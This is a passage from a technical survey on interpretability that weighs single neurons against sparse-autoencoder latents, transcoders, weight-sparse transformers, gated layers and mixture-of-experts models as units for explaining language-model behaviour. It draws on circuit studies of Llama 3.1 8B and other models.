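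The causal effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families, including Llama 3.1 8B. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mix of training data could explain the difference, but they did not test this.

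## Llama 3.1 8B: verb agreement and state capitals traced through neurons

Knowledge neurons and entity cells are supposed to explain an answer alone or in groups of about four, but most behaviours of a large model involve many more neurons. Researchers have usually traced these behaviours through learned latents because they expected circuits of neurons to be far too large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons in 32 layers. On a test of verb agreement, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. This is strong evidence against giving up neurons as units of explanation.

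### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every unit outside it to its average over a set of inputs and let the rest of the model run as usual. Their task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". Let m be the score (logit) of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over the test sentences. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, C̄ for everything outside the circuit, and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated. Then

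Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

Completeness(C) = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is the share of the behaviour that survives without the circuit, so a low value is good despite the name. Suppose the right verb leads by 5 points in the whole model, by 1 when everything is set to its average, by 4.6 when only the circuit runs normally, and by 1.4 when only the rest of the model does. Faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

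Both scores are necessary because a model may have two sets of neurons that can each do the task. A circuit that contains only one set would have a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1.

A faithful circuit omits little that makes a difference to the behaviour. However, neither score falls when the circuit's neurons also respond to unrelated things. Suppose the input to the layer of four neurons A, B, C and D contains feature AB, and we ablate neurons by setting them to their average of 1/2. Ablating C and D leaves the readout for AB at 1, while ablating A and B reduces it to 0. The circuit of A and B therefore gets perfect scores, although each of its neurons also responds to two other features.

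### Neurons on the right side of the output matrix

Earlier comparisons between neurons and latents often used the coordinates of a feed-forward block's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, as the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output matrix, which are neurons in the narrower sense. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates with the same faithfulness and completeness.

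They think this is because the nonlinearity gives the activations a privileged basis, which the output lacks. The scores that estimate each unit's effect also varied more among neurons than among output coordinates and had more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring neurons were spread through the layers, whereas the highest-scoring output coordinates were nearly all in the last two. Some of the earlier evidence against neurons was therefore about output coordinates instead.

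### How RelP scores a neuron

Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers estimate their effects from slopes. The usual method is integrated gradients. Dai and colleagues used a version of it to find knowledge neurons. Here it averages the slope of m as a neuron moves from its value on one sentence to its value on another. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than latent circuits. Arora and colleagues eliminated this difference with relevance patching (RelP).

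1. Run the model on a sentence and record all its internal values.
2. Hold three things constant at their recorded values: the divisor in each normalisation step, the weights with which attention mixes tokens, and the factor by which the nonlinearity scales its input.
3. Work backwards from the output to find the slope of m with respect to every neuron, and halve the slope wherever the path runs through a product of two terms.
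4. Multiply each neuron's slope by the difference between its value on this sentence and its value on a counterpart sentence, in which the subject has the other number.
5. Average the results over the training pairs and keep the neurons with the highest scores.

The halving is needed because Llama computes each neuron's activation as a product. With the nonlinearity's factor held at s, the activation is a = s·g·u, where g and u both depend linearly on the input. If s = 1, g = 3 and u = 4, then a = 12. The slope of a with respect to g is 4, and multiplying it by g gives 12. The same calculation for u also gives 12, so the input's total credit is 24, twice the activation. Without the halving, the credit would double every time a path went through a feed-forward block.

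RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. It uses the simplified model only to rank neurons, and the faithfulness tests run on the original model. But the ranking leaves out some of a neuron's effects. An entropy neuron works almost entirely by changing the normalisation's divisor, which RelP holds constant, so the neuron should score close to zero however large its effect. RelP also ignores a neuron's effect on later layers' attention patterns. On a public benchmark that scores larger components, such as attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, RelP's average over five tasks only equalled that of a simpler gradient method.

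### Two hundred neurons for a verb

The agreement test has four types of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject. Two others contain a relative clause, and the model must supply either the verb inside it ("The athlete that the managers *like*") or the verb after it ("The athlete that the managers like *does*"). In the last type, a second noun comes between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". For each type, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the circuit and 40 others to test it.

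With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four types. The latents came from Llama Scope, a published set of autoencoders with eight latents for every coordinate of the vectors they reconstruct. If anything, the comparison favored the latents, because a latent circuit could include an autoencoder's error term (whatever it fails to reconstruct) as a single unit, even though that term may contain anything.

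The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two different tokens as two units, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. For example, in the circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun.

Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the blocks' outputs when Arora and colleagues chose the circuits without matched pairs of sentences, multiplying each slope by the neuron's own activation, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The same was true when they set ablated units to zero instead of their average. In two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again did far better than outputs and came close to latents.

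Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 best neurons and needed about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to take in, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent.

### What a narrow question hides

The argument against the single neuron is compatible with a set of two hundred neurons explaining an output. If anything, the result supports the complaint that one neuron holds only a fragment of what matters. But it undermines a further step that researchers have often taken, from "one neuron is the wrong unit" to "explanations should cite latents instead of neurons". An explanation of verb agreement needs a sizeable set of units whether they are neurons or latents.

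The result's implications for polysemantic neurons are harder to determine. The test sentences vary the number of the subject and keep nearly everything else the same. Ablated neurons also stay at their average activation, so they still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as being in English. The result therefore concerns only why the model prefers a plural verb to a singular one in sentences of this form. If a neuron also responds to legal citations or Korean, this test would not detect it.

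In the four-neuron layer, when all six features are equally common, neuron A supplies 0.19 of the 0.65 bits needed to tell whether AB is present. If the test inputs contain only AB and CD, equally often, neuron A is on for every AB and off for every CD, so it supplies the full 1 bit needed and no irrelevant information. The neuron is still just as polysemantic, but the test inputs no longer include the other features that activate it.

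In the agreement circuits, a neuron in layer 19 has negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values, less cleanly, on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another, in layer 30, is positive at the end of joined names such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in German and Ukrainian. The signs differ between languages, so an account of either neuron that fits the English test sentences could be quite wrong in other languages, even if each neuron arguably responds to a single property, plurality.

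Citing such a neuron is fine if the question is specifically about English sentences of this form, but it would be a mistake to generalise from those sentences.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had already traced this question in a Claude model using learned latents, and found that the model first retrieves Texas and then its capital. In Llama, Arora and colleagues kept the 257 neurons whose RelP scores were each at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

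From these they hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues had reported, with six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for Dallas, two for Texas, four for saying a capital and three for saying "Austin".

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group had no such effect. Perhaps the model hardly uses the word "state" here because "capital" and "Dallas" already determine the answer, or perhaps other neurons make up for the loss.

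This is good evidence that Llama retrieves Texas as a step toward answering Austin, and that a few neurons can disrupt the retrieval. It is weaker evidence about whether the single neuron is the right grain, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons whose descriptions made sense, knew which groups to look for, and didn't assign a role to 234 other neurons. Steering also shows only that the groups influence the answer. Unlike faithfulness, it doesn't measure how much of the answer would remain if only the 23 neurons ran normally.

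### One neuron for saying a capital

The highest-scoring neuron in the group for saying a capital is neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079). Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. On most of the questions, changing this neuron alone made the model answer with the state instead of its capital, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin". The multiplier was never negative, so this test avoids the weakness of the Obama cell test.

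This single neuron is therefore about the right grain for explaining why the model said "Austin" rather than "Texas". It can't explain why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", because it is active on every question in the set, so the Texas neurons are better for that. The neuron may also be active in quite different texts, but the 50 questions cover only state capitals.

The effect also held in a majority of cases, not all, and some answers may be easier to change than others. In a later experiment on one of these questions, about a city in Georgia, the model favoured "Georgia" over "Atlanta" under almost every ablation. Where the model initially favours the state and the capital almost equally, a small change to any of several neurons could determine which one it answers.

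### Twelve neurons that are always on

Arora and colleagues removed 12 neurons from these circuits by hand. They had found the same 12 at many tokens in every dataset, and concluded that neurons that are always active give no information about a particular task.

Leaving out constantly active neurons seems right when explaining why the model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". An explanation of why one house burned down and its neighbour did not would likewise leave out oxygen, although neither house could burn without it. The verb-agreement test with paired sentences excludes such neurons automatically, because RelP multiplies by the difference in a neuron's value between the two sentences, which is zero if the value stays the same. The Dallas circuit had no second sentence, so constantly active neurons scored highly and had to be removed separately.

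But these neurons do cause the output in Woodward's minimal sense. An account of what the model needs to answer at all would have to include them, so leaving them out of the circuit makes it look more specialised than it is. Shilov, Fel and colleagues also studied Llama 3.1 8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). They used an automatic rule to find 17 "always on" neurons, at least three of which are among the 12. They left these neurons running when they tested whether a small group was sufficient.

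### Labels that don't fit

Some of the 23 neurons have descriptions that don't quite match their group. One of the neurons for saying "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'". A neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston.

The descriptions are based on the inputs that activate a neuron, but for a neuron in layer 30 of 32, its effect on the output probably matters more. The neuron may well promote "Austin" even if no simple description of its inputs mentions the city. It may also be polysemantic, in which case the group's label names only the effect that matters for this question.

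The gap between a neuron's automatic description and its role is wider in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose RelP score depends on the last digit of the sum. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random sum ending in a given digit scores higher than a random sum that doesn't. Neuron L21/N10677 has an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1, but its automatic description mentions the word "and" before lists. A neuron for sums ending in 7 has a description about how years are formatted in texts on American presidents.

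Arora and colleagues searched in the same way for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found none. The neurons they did find are therefore not flukes of a large search, and L21/N10677 probably helps to produce the digit 1. But if its description is even roughly accurate, it does something else in ordinary prose, which the 10,000 additions could not reveal because they contained no lists of nouns.

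### The case against latents, and a way to group neurons

Arora and colleagues defend neurons mostly by pointing to the faults of latents, such as splitting and the uninterpretable error that an autoencoder leaves behind. A researcher following a model through its training also needs new latents as the model changes, but the neurons are always there. Arora and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a new set of learned units should show that it does better than neurons.

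They also suggest, but didn't test, that newer designs encourage sparse neurons, because models now compute each neuron as a product and some send each token through only part of a layer. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, automates the picking and grouping that were previously done by hand. It computes a two-part profile for each neuron in a circuit: how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely answer. It then groups neurons by the harmonic mean of their similarities on the two parts, which is low if either similarity is low. With similarities of 0.9 for the inputs and 0.1 for the outputs, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only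 0.18. This separates neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions. A language model then writes a description of each group, and another predicts the group's profile from the description.

For the hand-made groups of the Dallas circuit, the language model's descriptions predicted input profiles about as well as a human expert's (mean correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). They predicted output profiles better than the expert's did (0.81 versus 0.65). The group for saying "Austin" remained hard to describe from its inputs, and the language model's description reached a correlation of only 0.44.

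The researchers also tested the automatic groups by setting each one to zero, a gentler intervention than steering with negative numbers. With no group set to zero, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent.

| Group set to zero | "Austin" | Next most likely, or new top answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a capital city | below 0.2% | "Texas", 93.4% |
| Dallas and Texas | 52.7% | "Oklahoma", 22.1% |
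| Starting to name a capital | 87.9% | "Texas", 9.3% |
| Each of 22 other groups | 94.1% to 98.4% | "Texas" or "The", under 3% |

Only one of the 25 groups changed the top answer. Most of the neurons that RelP selects for this question therefore make little difference even as groups, and a proportional explanation could probably leave them out. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* uses a language model to group units by their descriptions alone, and it finds a group for the intermediate state in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. But a language model that knows Dallas is in Texas might propose such a group anyway, so the groups also need a causal test.

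Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt in which a user in a hurry asks about leftover pills. The model sometimes recommends taking all of them at once, and 28 percent of its answers in their runs were harmful. Setting a group of 13 neurons that are active on the word "pills" to zero raised the share of harmful answers to 88 percent, but it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5 to 21 percent. Small groups of neurons can thus control behaviour outside templated sentences, at least when researchers find the groups on variants of the same prompt.

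### Circuits in unselected text

Researchers chose verb agreement, capitals and addition as tasks because they expected a clean mechanism. Shilov and colleagues started instead from 10 million passages of web text, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. For each passage, they estimated which neurons mattered most for predicting the next token, then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their separate frequencies. An algorithm divided the resulting network into groups of up to 128 neurons.

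They tested the groups on another 10 million passages. A group counted as explaining part of a prediction if ablating it changed the prediction substantially, while ablating all the other neurons in the same layers, except the always-on ones, changed it very little. By this standard, some group explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3 percent of passages, at least four layers in 8.7 percent, and at least twelve in 3.3 percent.

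For about nine passages in ten, the search found no small set of neurons that accounts for even one layer's part in the prediction. Shilov and colleagues point out that the search itself may be to blame for some of these failures. Their test is also stricter than the one for verb agreement, because it covers the whole prediction rather than a choice between two verbs. Even so, the success on verb agreement is probably not typical.

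The groups that do work can work very well. One consists of six neurons in six layers that make the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". When Shilov and colleagues kept only these six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the probability of the model's preferred word changed by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.42 when they removed the six. Of the 20,339 passages in which the full group passed the tests, 99.7 percent ended in "an", so the neurons do not look selective only because the test was narrow.

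None of the six neurons is an adequate explanation on its own. Removing any one of them has almost no effect on the prediction, because the others still favour a vowel, and only removing several disrupts it. An explanation that cites one neuron wrongly suggests that that neuron was needed. The proportional cause is that enough of the six were active, which is a fact about the neurons as a group.

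*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined how much the latents in 13 published transcoders differ from neurons. Transcoders are auxiliary networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using sparse latents. In later layers, over half of all latent activity typically came from latents that closely match a single neuron, both in what they respond to and in what they add to the output. These latents were also the most likely to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start. Researchers could therefore have used neurons to explain much of what they have explained with latents in late layers.

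The match is only approximate. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a latent was typically active about a third as often as its neuron. The neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents when the researchers looked only at their strongest activations, but clearly harder to interpret over the whole range. A transcoder seems to keep the part of a neuron's activity that has one meaning and drop the weaker, more mixed part.

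Neurons also did badly on pairs of words, as they had in Pythia. For each of 1,500 pairs, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the neuron that best separated text with the pair from text without it. These neurons had a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.988, but the text that activated each one most was almost never the word pair. For transcoder latents, it was the pair in 75.6 percent of cases.

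## Transformers trained with few connections

Training rewarded the language models discussed so far only for predicting text, not for giving each neuron a single role. Their neurons may therefore have mixed roles because of how people usually train networks, rather than because of a limit on what neurons can do. Several groups have tested this by changing a network's architecture or training to align its features with its neurons. The clearest results come from restricting how many connections each neuron has, though so far this has worked only in small models.

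### Neurons that compete

An early attempt changed the nonlinearity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with one that makes the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j),

where x is the list of inputs to the nonlinearity. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that occupies one neuron keeps its strength, while a feature spread over several loses most of it, so training has a reason to align features with neurons.

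On its own, the change made the models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalisation step after the new function made them match ordinary models at every size up to 50 billion parameters.

To see whether the neurons were easier to understand, some of the researchers looked at the text that activated a neuron most, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one to two minutes to find a rule that covered at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60 percent of neurons, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers, they succeeded for 42 percent, compared with 33 percent in the ordinary model. They looked at 60 neurons per model, so the gap at 64 layers is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

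The normalisation step may also have undone some of the benefit. If the competition shrinks a whole pattern of activity, the normalisation enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the network still represents many features across several neurons, using weak activations that an observer would overlook. One of them checked this by sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result fits with the recovery in performance once the normalisation was in place.

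They later added a warning about their measure because a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about the rest of its range, especially in a model designed to make strong activations clean. So the competing neurons are easier to label, but we don't know how many are monosemantic.

### Equal loss with different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used a setting in which the features were known. They squeezed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover them. On average, eight features were present at once. The neurons outnumbered the features, so each feature could have one to itself. For neuron i, they measured

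r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j)),

where h_i(F_j) is the neuron's activation when feature j is present alone at full strength. The value is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature. It would be 1/3 for neuron A in the four-neuron layer, which responds equally to AB, AC and AD.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. These neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference. Starting the biases at around −1 reliably led training to the monosemantic solution. A second task, involving absolute values, needed further adjustments, but the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss on it.

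A network does not always need mixed neurons to reach a low loss, and where training starts can affect which kind it ends up with. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, which mainly adjust how confident the network is in its output. The more serious obstacle to making a language model monosemantic is that each layer would need an enormous number of neurons if text contains millions of features. Jermyn and colleagues tried some simple ways of using sparsity to reduce the computation that extra neurons require, but these raised the loss considerably.

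### Scarce neurons and scarce connections

Sparse activity alone doesn't prevent a neuron from responding to several features, as Bricken and colleagues found when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. In their example with one on-off neuron and four features, the loss is lower if the neuron responds to both features A and B (0.69) than if it responds to A alone.

That example has only one neuron, but suppose neurons are plentiful and connections are scarce. The mixed neuron needs four connections, two to read A and B and two to raise the scores of the tokens that follow them. Two separate neurons, one for A and one for B, also need four connections in total, so mixing saves a neuron but no connections. The separate neurons also lower the loss to (1/2) ln 2 ≈ 0.35.

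Mixing features A and B in one neuron saves a connection if both promote the same token, because the shared neuron needs two inputs but only one output. But the token's score is then the same whether the input was A or B, so the shared neuron would still be the right unit for explaining that score. A limit on connections therefore removes much of the incentive to mix that Bricken and colleagues identified, but not all of it, because a real network still has a fixed number of neurons and may have far more features.

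### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed such a limit on small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, which is equivalent to removing those connections. They lowered the number of weights kept over the first half of training, from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

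They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that performs each one. The procedure attaches a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a coordinate that a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the training text. An optimiser adjusts the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The final circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 percent for the right token.

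This test is harder than the one for neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablated neurons still supplied whatever the test sentences had in common. An average over all training text doesn't supply that shared information, so the circuit has to include it.

At equal task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not make up for its loss.

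Part of the factor of 16 may come from Gao and colleagues' main measure of size, which counts connections rather than neurons. Ten neurons that read from the same ten coordinates have 100 connections in a dense model, even if few of those matter, but might have only 15 in a sparse one. The result shows that sparse circuits are much simpler to trace, but not that they contain 16 times fewer neurons.

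### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. One of the 20 tasks is to choose the right closing mark. The full circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond. Neuron 985 is positive for either kind of mark. Neuron 460 is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
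2. A later attention head uses the signal from neuron 985 as its key, which determines how much attention a token receives.
3. At the end of the string, the head looks for tokens with a high key and finds the opening mark.
4. The head copies the signal from neuron 460 to the end of the string. A positive signal favours a double closing mark and a negative signal favours a single one.

(The paper's text calls 985 and 460 neurons, but the caption to its diagram calls them residual channels. The numbers may belong to the channels that the two neurons write to.)

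Neuron 985 determines how strong the head's signal is, and neuron 460 determines which mark it favours. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 4 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The opening mark then receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 10), or about 85 percent, of the attention. If neuron 460 supplies +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head's output is +0.85 or −0.85. Without neuron 985, all eleven tokens would receive equal attention and the output would be only +0.09 or −0.09.

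The value of neuron 460 almost completely explains why the model closed the string with a double quotation mark rather than a single one. Neuron 985 and the attention head are also necessary, but they do the same thing for both kinds of mark, so they don't account for that choice. They explain why the model took its information from the opening mark rather than from some other token.

On these prompts, the objection that a neuron is only a fragment of a feature doesn't apply to neuron 460. The circuit has no second neuron for the type of mark, and ablating the circuit shows that the rest of the model has no adequate backup. In Pythia, by contrast, three neurons together detected "social security", and in Llama six neurons favoured a vowel after "an".

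It is less certain whether the neuron also brings in irrelevant distinctions. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes were exactly monosemantic over the whole training text and others were not. They show one example, the coordinate that the attention head writes to, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose it because it was so clean, and they don't show the same data for neuron 460. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections in total. The circuit uses 9 of them, so any other role has to involve the remaining 32. A person could inspect all of these, but could not inspect every connection of a typical neuron in a dense model.

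Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all earlier tokens, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did fail on them, and dense models of similar ability failed too.

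This is stronger evidence for an explanation than a good score on the task, because the prediction covers inputs that the researchers didn't use to find the circuit. But it supports explaining the model through attention channels and residual coordinates rather than neurons, since the channels and coordinates carry the count. The researchers also simplified the circuit by hand, leaving out 48 feed-forward neurons whose contribution they judged redundant.

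*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines an even finer grain, the individual weight. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of dense models such as the smallest Pythia.

### What sparse connections cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, mainly because graphics processors handle solid blocks of numbers faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

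At a fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. One would expect this if mixing saves neurons, because a wider network has more neurons to share the same connections.

Even in the larger models, circuits for harder tasks often spread a concept over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues consider two explanations. The models may still be too narrow, with thousands of units per layer where autoencoders have millions of latents, or a little superposition may always be useful. The neuron could be the right unit throughout a network under the first explanation but not the second, and the experiments don't show which is correct.

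Their faithfulness test could also be stricter. It replaces every supposedly irrelevant node with its average value, while a stricter test uses the node's value on some other, randomly chosen text. In early experiments, the stricter test was much harder for the circuits to pass.

Since most people will go on using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back at every block. A researcher can change one coordinate in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. When Gao and colleagues changed a coordinate for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became far more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar change made it more likely to put a colon after "return True",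 as if the line had begun with "while", but the effect was weaker.

These experiments suggest that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in some direction. They don't show that any of its neurons represents it, because both changes were to the residual stream. As Gao and colleagues point out, a bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so using one to explain the dense model again means depending on an auxiliary network.

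### Gated layers

Few developers would accept a hundredfold increase in cost for cleaner neurons. But Arora and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that some designs developers already use for other reasons might also make neurons cleaner. One such design is the gated layer, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two terms. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use a gate called SwiGLU.

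Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, compared gated and ungated neurons on artificial data. The inputs fall into 25 or 50 clusters, and within each cluster the right answer depends on different directions in the input. The network has 4,096 neurons and never sees which cluster an input belongs to. A neuron counts as specialised if its weights point almost entirely towards one cluster's centre and the directions that matter there. It then gets a score for how far its activity is confined to that cluster,

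M = E[h² | own cluster] / Σ_r E[h² | cluster r],

where h is its activation. The table gives the approximate share of active neurons that are specialised and have an M above one half, obtained by multiplying the averages that Abedsoltan and colleagues report.

| Nonlinearity | 25 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, one direction each | 50 clusters, three directions each |
|---|---|---|---|
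| ReLU | 10% | 22% | 24% |
| ReGLU (ReLU with a gate) | 42% | 75% | 95% |
| GELU | 36% | 49% | 56% |
| SwiGLU (gated, with a function similar to GELU) | 41% | 27% | 36% |

Adding a gate to a ReLU layer helped in every case. SwiGLU, the gate that language models use, did slightly better than GELU in the first experiment and much worse in the other two. These networks also had 4,096 neurons for at most 50 clusters, so there was little pressure for clusters to share neurons. The results therefore give no clear reason to expect Llama's gates to make its neurons cleaner. A direct comparison between language models with and without gates would be more informative.

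### Mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Developers use this design because it saves computation. It also resembles sparse connections, since each token bypasses most of the layer's neurons.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) applied sparse probes, the method used on the Pythia models, to 12 language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code. Single neurons in experts detected most of the concepts nearly as well as larger sets did, whereas single neurons in dense models did much worse. The number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven billion. The advantage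 was smallest in Mixtral, which sends each token to a quarter of its experts, and larger in a Qwen3 model that sends each token to about 6 percent of its experts.

However, the method favours experts in two ways. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues tried every expert in every layer and kept the best, so a model with more experts had more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron responds to every French token that reaches its expert and to nothing else, but the router sends only a tenth of all French tokens there. The neuron's F1 score would be 1 in this test, but 0.18 if the test included all French tokens, because the neuron misses nine tenths of them.

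Leaving out the other tokens is partly justified, because an expert's neurons have no effect on tokens the router never sends to it, so how they might have responded to those tokens is irrelevant. This could make the neuron a less coarse explanation, but it would also cover less of the feature. To explain how the model handles French, we would also have to cite the router and the other experts.

The study also measures only how well neurons track concepts, and a neuron can track a concept with almost no effect on the output, as the German neurons in Pythia did. Relying on toy models in which sparser routing reduces superposition would be equally premature, because *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition" and notes that neurons can remain polysemantic even when features don't overlap.

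Herbst and colleagues prefer a coarser unit than the neuron. They argue that a whole expert usually performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Such an expert might explain why the model closed a bracket instead of continuing the formula. To explain why the model chose a square bracket over a round one, we would probably need a smaller unit inside the expert, as we needed neuron 460 to explain the choice of quotation mark.
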